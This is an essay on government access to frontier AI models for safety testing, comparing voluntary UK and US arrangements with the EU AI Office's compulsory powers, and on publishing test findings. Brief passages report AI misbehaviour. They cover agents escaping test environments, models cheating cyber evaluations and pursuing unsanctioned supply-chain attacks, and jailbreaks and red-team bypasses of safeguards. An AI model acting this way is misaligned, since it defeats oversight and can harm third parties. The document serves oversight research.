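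The changes may be less worrying than that, and may have widened access in some areas, because the Action Plan called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Outsiders can't check this because the texts of the agreements aren't public. In the same month, the Commerce Department took down part of its website describing the new agreements.

Britain's place in the arrangement is also less clear. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with AISI on its feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 the two governments agreed to advance the partnership between their testing bodies and exchange staff, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK. NIST's announcement of May 2026 doesn't mention AISI. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July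 2026, but that model is Chinese, so the test doesn't show that CAISI may still share what it learns about American models.

### The record of voluntary access

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. Nobody published the details of the companies' promises. In February 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

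Two months later, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving AISI access, and that Anthropic hadn't let AISI test the models launched in March. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but "very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to meet separate demands in every jurisdiction and said the company's main relationship was with the American institute. AISI had not claimed to test every company's models, so its own report and Politico's could both be true. No text of any agreement had been published, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had broken a promise.

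Access improved soon after. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the American institute. The American agreements followed in August, and by the end of the year the two institutes had published joint pre-deployment tests of a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

The next dispute concerned Google, which had joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in promising to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in their risk assessments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, until weeks later. That August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that AISI was among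 the model's outside testers. The dispute was partly about timing, because tests done after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

Google's later conduct was better. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company's account of its December memorandum, promised joint reports and more sharing of models and data. According to a parliamentary question in January 2026, Google DeepMind gave AISI access to Gemini 3 before release, though there is no evidence that the open letter caused this.

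AISI secured its best access that spring. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a few organisations to have both Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release. The think tank CEPA reported that AISI was the only non-American body given Mythos to judge its safety.

AISI also kept its access after Mythos was announced. In May it tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. If Anthropic had ended access at the announcement, AISI's published finding would have been out of date a month later. AISI also warned that some of its tests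 understated what the models could do, because it had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text), compared with up to 100 million in other experiments.

It is harder to tell whether AISI made better use of its access than CAISI did. The 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic cards that Transformer compared credited only AISI with finding vulnerabilities. But developers decide whom to credit in their cards, and CAISI may report its most serious discoveries through classified channels.

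### September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, without letting AISI test it. Citing the Financial Times, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that similar American organisations had received the model. The article called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, but if Politico's 2024 reporting was right, it had happened before.

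Anthropic did not tell AISI why it was denied access, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. But The Indian Express reported that AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access. That suggests AISI was denied access because it is outside the US, not because Anthropic feared its findings.

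On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that this time the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for the models to be held back from AISI. A senior US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But the Cabinet Office had said earlier that month that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both statements can be true only if American testers had finished with Astra first, or if officials hadn't enforced the policy.

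The White House's framework, which provides for a voluntary preview of up to 30 days, also puts the US government ahead of other partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a "narrow few" increasingly decide who gets access to frontier models as a matter of national security.

AISI regained its access in October after British ministers lobbied for it. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because the only model he named as being tested by AISI was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the renewed access came too late for AISI to test September's models before their launch.

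### Would developers disclose anyway?

Some economists would expect most developers to volunteer access even if no law required it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately showed why a seller might reveal even unflattering facts. If buyers know that a seller has information and could prove it, they take silence as bad news.

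Suppose three developers each know how risky their own model is, on a scale from 0 to 10. A's model scores 2, B's scores 5 and C's scores 8. Customers prefer safer models and know these three scores, but not which developer has which. Each developer can let AISI test its model and publish an accurate score at no cost.

| Who has published | Risk customers assume for each silent developer | Who gains by publishing next |
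|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (2 + 5 + 8) ÷ 3 = 5 | A, whose 2 is better than 5 |
| A | (5 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6.5 | B, whose 5 is better than 6.5 |
| A and B | 8 | Nobody, because customers already know C's score |

C never agrees to a test, yet everyone learns that its model is the riskiest. If the real market worked like this, AISI would need no legal powers, because refusing a test would damage a developer as much as a bad report would.

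Suppose the White House asks B to withhold its model from AISI. A publishes, and B and C both stay silent. Customers don't know which of them was asked to withhold its model, so they assume 6.5 for each. B looks riskier than it is and C looks safer than it is, so C has a reason to welcome the restriction on its competitor. Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when the White House's request gave developers an explanation for silence that was unrelated to risk.

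C does even better if customers don't notice that anything is missing. AISI keeps much of its research private, so the lack of a report on C's model could mean that C refused, or that AISI tested the model and didn't publish the results. If customers assume an average risk of 5, C is better off with no report than with a published score of 8.

The British government makes this confusion worse by declining to say which models AISI has received. The MP or peer who mentioned Gemini 3 also asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on its access because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The MP Anneliese Dodds later complained that AISI's pre-release analysis hadn't stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing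 over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. At the time, the public had no way to know whether AISI had ever received the model.

Secrecy is reasonable before launch, when a competitor could profit from learning that a model exists, but much harder to justify a month later. AISI could then publish whether it asked for the model, which version it received and when, and whether the developer or a government refused. Publishing this would not reveal any test questions or weaknesses, and it would let customers tell B from C.

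Even a full list wouldn't help if customers didn't care about the risk. A company that buys a coding assistant worries about its own data and bills, but a biological attack would mostly harm people who never bought the model. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking may even attract buyers, who take it as proof that the model is powerful. The disclosure argument is therefore weakest for the dangers that governments most want to test for.

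Political pressure may explain these agreements better than customers do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements with CAISI a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, but they had good reason to expect some oversight and to prefer that it be voluntary.

### Evaluators chosen by developers

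Developers also invite private testers. Google DeepMind used Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others, to test Gemini 3, according to Isaac and Larter. Private testers can bring skills that a government lacks, and a minister can't tell them what to study.

Developers can put pressure on private researchers because they control access to their models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) describes developers as "gatekeepers" who can favour research that matches their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Some subsidise researchers' access, and their terms of service may let them suspend the accounts of people who probe a model for weaknesses. A developer can also replace a private tester without attracting attention, whereas newspapers reported Anthropic's decision to leave out AISI. Because AISI has no legal protection against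 developers, that publicity is probably its best protection.

Private testers also make mistakes, and one firm's mistake can affect several developers. IT Pro reported that "misconfigurations" at Irregular, a private testing company, led to incidents involving AI from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

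An evaluator embedded in the company could fill the largest gap in AISI's access. They could watch a model during training and see how staff used it before launch, instead of receiving a finished version and a deadline. But they might come under the same pressure as the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the regulator. Their independence would depend largely on who selects and pays them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they may speak to AISI or CAISI without the company's permission.

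On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that he described it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

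An auditor of internal controls, unlike a model tester, might check that a company had run every test its own policy required and that a senior manager had signed off on the launch. If the policy required only easy tests, the company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The auditor would be most useful alongside AISI or CAISI, for example by confirming that the version they tested was the one the company released.

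Private testing firms were already at work when the companies made these promises. By early October, the companies seem to have done no more than promise the embedded evaluators and the Accord's auditors. A company that never appointed an auditor would face embarrassment at most, but it would be breaking the law under the audit requirement that Congress is considering.

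## Getting access by legal compulsion

A developer that refuses to share a model with AISI or CAISI breaks no law. But if it refuses the EU's AI Office, the European Commission can fine it and, in a serious case, tell it to withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Act nearly always says that the Commission "may" use them, so it can also choose not to.

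### From a first letter to a fine

The procedure begins with Article 91 of the amended EU AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to check compliance. For every general-purpose model, those documents include technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also document their safety tests, efforts to reduce risks, serious incidents and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

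The Commission can request information from a developer without suspecting a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer must reply, and it remains responsible for mistakes even if its lawyers wrote the reply. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and no rule requires it to follow the dialogue with a request.

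The second step is to test the model. Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate a model when the answers to an information request didn't give it enough information to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board first. The Office decides whether an answer was good enough and whether a risk is worth investigating, so neither situation automatically leads to a test.

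The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules on access. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off logging. AISI has to negotiate for each of these. Developers' employees often work with versions that lack safeguards, so the Office could probably demand a "helpful only" version.

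The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't rule them out. A strict ban might have left too few candidates because, as Christoph warns, few independent evaluators can assess frontier models, and some of them have already worked for developers. A developer's objection can end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

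The third step is in *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation and foreign developers' representatives in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to take steps to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

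This wording leaves a gap because Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can order a developer to reduce such a risk, even if the developer's own documents already reveal the danger. A shortage of testers could delay the order. Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawing the model, though judges would surely expect good evidence for such a drastic step.

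A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding and then close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Settling is quick, but customers might never learn how dangerous the model was.

The last step is a fine under *Article 101*, which applies if a developer has, intentionally or negligently, breached the Act, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access for an evaluation or ignored a measure. The maximum in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no lower maximum.

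| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million, or 5% of turnover | About 18 days |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | About 11 days |

The fixed amount matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million, the point at which 3% equals €15 million. For a large developer, €600 million is less than two weeks' sales, and it might risk the fine if it expected a new model to earn far more. The threat of losing the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

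Developers have several rights before they have to pay a fine. The Commission must send them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. They can see the documents that the findings cite, with other companies' secrets removed, and their outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see an unredacted file. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, the Act also borrows rights from the EU's general rules on product safety checks, which let a company learn the grounds for a decision and normally comment before it is made. Developers can also challenge a decision in the EU courts.

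Under these rights, the developer's outside experts might get to read unpublished test questions if the Commission based a fine on them. The Office would then have to consider writing new ones.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. Investigators may need that long for a complicated case, but commissioners could also use the time to wait out a trade dispute. The Commission needs a formal decision to close proceedings it has opened, but it doesn't have to adopt any decision if it never opens them.

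### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office started with information requests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first ones to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them the same week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about them on LinkedIn.

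The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received them about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Her figures roughly match the total of more than 30 in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), so Mondaq's count of more than 30 for the copyright questions alone is probably too high.

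The safety questions covered how developers secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance with the letters on how to carry out an outside evaluation, so developers also learned what it would expect next time.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that a reply was optional. Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for some AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request, although it can be punished for a misleading reply. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a developer that ignored a request under it would risk the full 3% fine.

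On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, to which the scientific panel had contributed, about agents that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers didn't always know what their agents were doing. She described formal investigations as a possible next step, so the Office was still at the start of the procedure.

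The Commission's ability to test models lags behind its legal right to access them. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and that an unnamed EU official admitted it could happen again. The Commission is also still building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

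It is also unclear whether the right covers unreleased models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the law, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests about the escaped agents as a test of this question. If the four members are right, the Office's powers are weakest in the weeks before launch, when AISI's voluntary access is most useful.

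Regnier's position has some support in the Act. The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the law didn't cover anything before release. But this duty to notify doesn't require developers to hand over the model. Many older models are also out of reach for now, because developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

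### Reporting duties in the United States

The US briefly had a federal reporting duty. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used Executive Order 14110 to direct the commerce secretary to require anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ training operations to report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests.

Biden needed a statute to impose this on private companies, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. Critics objected that Congress had passed the law to secure military supplies, not to supervise AI safety, but no court ruled on the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export control agency proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

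A legal duty protects testers better than a voluntary agreement only if a new president can't cancel it in a day. This duty lasted less than 15 months. The voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 have already lasted longer, although CAISI has renegotiated them.

Several states have since passed or considered their own laws:

| Rule | What developers must report | Who receives it | Right to test the model |
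|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training plans, security and safety test results | Commerce Department | None |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of some risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None |

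The Commerce Department had testers at NIST, although they relied on voluntary access. California's emergency office mostly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York's financial regulator is used to examining companies, but it has no laboratory for frontier models. If a developer reported that a model had nearly helped someone make a pathogen, neither office could check the claim by testing the model. They could ask CAISI to test it, but CAISI has no legal duty to help.

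The state laws still help testers. Large developers must publish their safety policies, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. AISI could compare a developer's published account with what it finds in the model.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. An auditor with access to internal records could find incidents that a developer left out of its reports, which a state official who sees only the reports would probably miss. But an audit doesn't replace a test of the model, and an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have the same reason to be lenient as the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers.

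### What AISI would gain

British regulators already have powers that AISI lacks. The Financial Conduct Authority can demand documents from banks and other financial firms. It can also order a "skilled person" report, in which an outside expert examines a firm at the firm's expense, and it can choose the expert itself. With the same power, AISI could appoint a private evaluator to examine a company without giving the company a say in the choice.

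Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, can make a company run a test or demonstrate its algorithms while officials watch remotely. It can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answers, who can be prosecuted for letting the company give false information. A similar rule would help AISI because the named manager would have a personal reason to make sure that testers receive the right version of a model.

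If AISI had held both sets of powers on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it access, it could have asked in writing which versions existed, who had received them and why AISI had not. If Anthropic had left AISI out only because it was short of time, a deadline and the threat of a fine would probably have changed its priorities.

The powers would have helped much less if the obstacle was the American government. Anthropic would have had to disobey either Washington or London, and most of its staff and computers are in the US. The EU waited a long time for Mythos despite its much larger market and new law. A British law might also apply only to companies that offer a model in Britain, so a developer could avoid it by launching elsewhere first. Both British customers and AISI would then have to wait.

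### Would compulsion make reviews worse?

Developers may become less frank when a regulator can punish them. AISI has benefited from unpublished details about safeguards, which it might not have known to ask for in a formal notice. Under compulsion, a company's lawyers might provide only what the notice required.

Evidence from aviation supports this worry. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who report honest errors promptly, but it had NASA run the scheme because pilots didn't trust the agency that could punish them. The example also suggests the remedy that *Guardrails for Growth* proposes for Britain, which is to keep the testers separate from the people who impose fines.

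Voluntary disclosure is also not always complete. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office sent its requests to the two companies after judging that their voluntary disclosures were insufficient.

Litigation is a more practical problem. In 2025 the American message board 4chan ignored Ofcom's information requests and sued the regulator in a US federal court. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, but it refused to pay. Frontier developers have much more business to lose in Britain than 4chan does, but they can also afford better lawyers.

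Even without a lawsuit, proving a breach can take years, and a frontier model might be obsolete by then. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements in December 2026. After more than two and a half years, it had not yet made a final decision.

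Testers can get access much sooner than that, because the Commission can demand access to a model without first opening proceedings. A developer can challenge the demand in court, but under EU law a Commission decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The Commission can also impose interim measures in an emergency if there is initial evidence of a breach. Other countries could copy the rule on suspension, which stops a developer from delaying access for months by suing.

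Christoph also objects that the EU's system could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety. This criticism applies to American state laws, because the officials who receive the reports can't test the models. The Commission's handling of the online marketplace Temu is more encouraging. According to Fakti.bg's *EC*, the Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess its risks properly. It then looked beyond the risk assessment and provisionally found that Temu required test reports for only a small share of its goods and often didn't check them. The AI Office could similarly repeat a sample of a developer's safety tests, but it needs a working laboratory first, so the objection partly holds for now.

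Governments can also abuse compulsory powers for political ends. A government could overload a company it disliked with requests, or order its model off the market just before an election. The EU's interim measures are the most open to such abuse, because the Commission needs only initial evidence and may not have time for a full hearing. But governments can punish developers even without a review law, as the US Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic. If a statute sets out grounds, deadlines and appeals, the company can rely on them in court.

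Asking every comparable developer the same questions would help too. The safety requests of August 2026 are a reasonable precedent, since about ten companies from several countries received them. The Commission has been less even-handed about its code of practice. Under its guidelines, developers that haven't signed should expect more requests, according to Christoph, and Meta could see that as punishment for refusing. The Commission can answer that it has less information about those companies, but it would need to show that its extra questions provide the missing information.

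### Cooperation with a power in reserve

Voluntary and compulsory access have different weaknesses:

| | Voluntary access (AISI and CAISI) | Compulsory access (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Developers have often shared them | The law may not cover them |
| Depth | Whatever the developer accepts | Up to the access that the developer's employees have |
| If a developer refuses | Bad publicity | A fine or the loss of the market |
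| If the US government objects | AISI lost access to new models in September 2026 | The EU waited months for Mythos |

The Commission tries to combine voluntary cooperation with legal compulsion. It calls its informal compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. A developer that cooperates can discuss the scope and timing of a review, while one that refuses will get a formal demand with terms and a deadline set by the Commission. Most developers should prefer to cooperate, so the Commission shouldn't need to use its formal powers often. Article 101 gives developers another reason to cooperate, because the Commission must take their earlier commitments into account when it sets a fine.

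This works only if developers believe that the formal demand will come. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". That period ends in early February 2027. By November, civil society groups were asking EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Their concern is understandable, since commissioners who want to avoid a dispute with Washington could keep calling fruitless talks a dialogue instead of making a formal demand.

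A British law could avoid that by limiting ministers' discretion. Developers would have to tell AISI about a new frontier model a fixed number of working days before release, and the two sides could agree on the terms of access as they do now. If AISI didn't have the model by a second fixed date, a separate regulator would have to demand it, without waiting for a minister's approval. Ministers negotiating with the White House would dislike losing control of the timing, so the law could let them briefly suspend a demand if they told Parliament that they had done so and why.

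## Writing and publishing the finding

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. In early June, NIST's list of the centre's news and a CAISI page on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking together showed only five published reports on particular developers' models. One report can cover several evaluations, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of what the testers learned never reached the public.

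Several parties can influence what a report says and when it appears. The testers write it, their host department can edit or delay it, the developer can ask them to remove trade secrets, and security officials can ask for secrecy. Each has a legitimate reason to read a draft but could also misuse that access.

### What CAISI published before the halt

Two of the five are the joint reports with AISI from 2024. The other three cover Chinese models: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking after its release that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In the first DeepSeek report, CAISI found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

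The public heard less about weaknesses in American models, and sometimes heard about them from the developer. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The announcement was useful, but OpenAI chose the wording.

NIST had also held back a report before CAISI had that name. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in a NIST exercise and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Several people told Wired that NIST never published the finished report, to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. If these accounts are right, officials suppressed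 the report without waiting for an order, which is the "prior compliance" that worried the European Court of Justice.

### The deleted page and the June halt

Six days after the Commerce Department announced CAISI's new testing agreements in May 2026, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's staff had to take the announcement down but didn't learn why.

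A June Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, gave a possible explanation. Its unnamed sources said White House officials wanted the announcement removed while they completed the executive order on frontier models. That is plausible because the order would set up a rival testing process. Security is a less convincing reason, since NIST's text described the testing only in general terms and included no results.

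The same article reported that Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results within government. In her published statement, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She praised Cairncross and described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort".

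According to the article, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. Others in the administration were worried about security, since models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. Both explanations could be true. There is little sign that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had defended it against the White House by urging officials to preserve its power.

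The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, but nobody announced an end date, even after the order's testing framework became final in August. On 8 November, AP still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the security agencies' new role but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which gave them wide discretion to refuse. His office's press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), made the request more firmly.

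Ro Khanna, the Democrat who questioned the departures of CAISI's directors, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he cited reports that CAISI had stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship in its assessments of Chinese models. He asked for the reasons for the halt and the deleted page, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study the subject and, "as appropriate, publish" the results, wording that allows the administration to publish nothing.

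Budd wrote to the White House officials who reportedly helped to run CAISI. Khanna wrote to the secretary legally responsible for it and asked for answers by 1 September. Either man may have received a private reply, but CAISI had not resumed its regular reports by the time of AP's November article. Neither letter could compel a reply, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their committees could then subpoena the instruction to CAISI if it exists in writing.

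### What still appeared

CAISI still published some work during the halt. On 23 July it released a joint report with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and updated it on 12 August. The GLM-5.2 assessment that NIST displayed in November was not on the centre's news list in early June, so it probably appeared during the halt too.

The Kimi K3 report is fairly detailed. In one test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

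So CAISI still published some results for American models, but only for comparison with a Chinese one. Readers could learn that the American models were better at cyberattacks, but much less about whether their safeguards worked, because the testers had switched them off. CAISI reported on safeguards only for Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

The halt is best described as a stop to regular public reporting, with exceptions for Chinese models, so AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The Kimi K3 report doesn't prove that publication has resumed, since its conclusions suited an administration that wants American models to lead. The report covered only cyber capabilities, so the lack of a finding on censorship doesn't show that anyone removed one.

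### Which details need to stay secret

AP compares AI testing with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is only partly helpful, because AI test results could help criminals, who have little use for crash data.

Some parts of a report on a model are more dangerous to publish than others. A working jailbreak, exploit code or an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker immediately. Test questions should also stay private while they are in use. An overall score, a comparison with earlier models, the limits of the test and a statement that the safeguards failed would help an attacker much less.

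Even a score could help attackers choose the best model for their purpose. This is a stronger reason for secrecy when few people have access to the model. The Kimi K3 report came out four days before the developer planned to make the model available for anyone to download. Attackers would soon be able to test it themselves, and companies with weak networks had a reason to want the warning before then.

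Computer security researchers already separate warnings from technical details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. A review body could likewise announce that a model's safeguards had failed and publish the method of defeating them only after a repair, or never if no repair would work.

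The June halt was much broader than such a rule. Cairncross reportedly stopped whole assessments, including the parts that would have been safe to release. According to the Department of Commerce, Secretary Lutnick had set up CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations", so much of its work should have been suitable for at least a public summary.

### What AISI publishes about the companies it depends on

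The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal protection for its findings either, but in 2026 it published several that developers would probably have preferred to keep private. The table draws on AISI's list of its publications.

| 2026 | Developer | Published result | Likely to be unwelcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks | Partly; it also advertised the model's power |
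| About the end of April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations | Partly, for the same reason |
| 21 July | Not specified | AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations | Yes |
| 28 September | OpenAI | In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models | Yes |
| 23 October | Anthropic | AISI examined why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | Yes, for Anthropic and for AISI |

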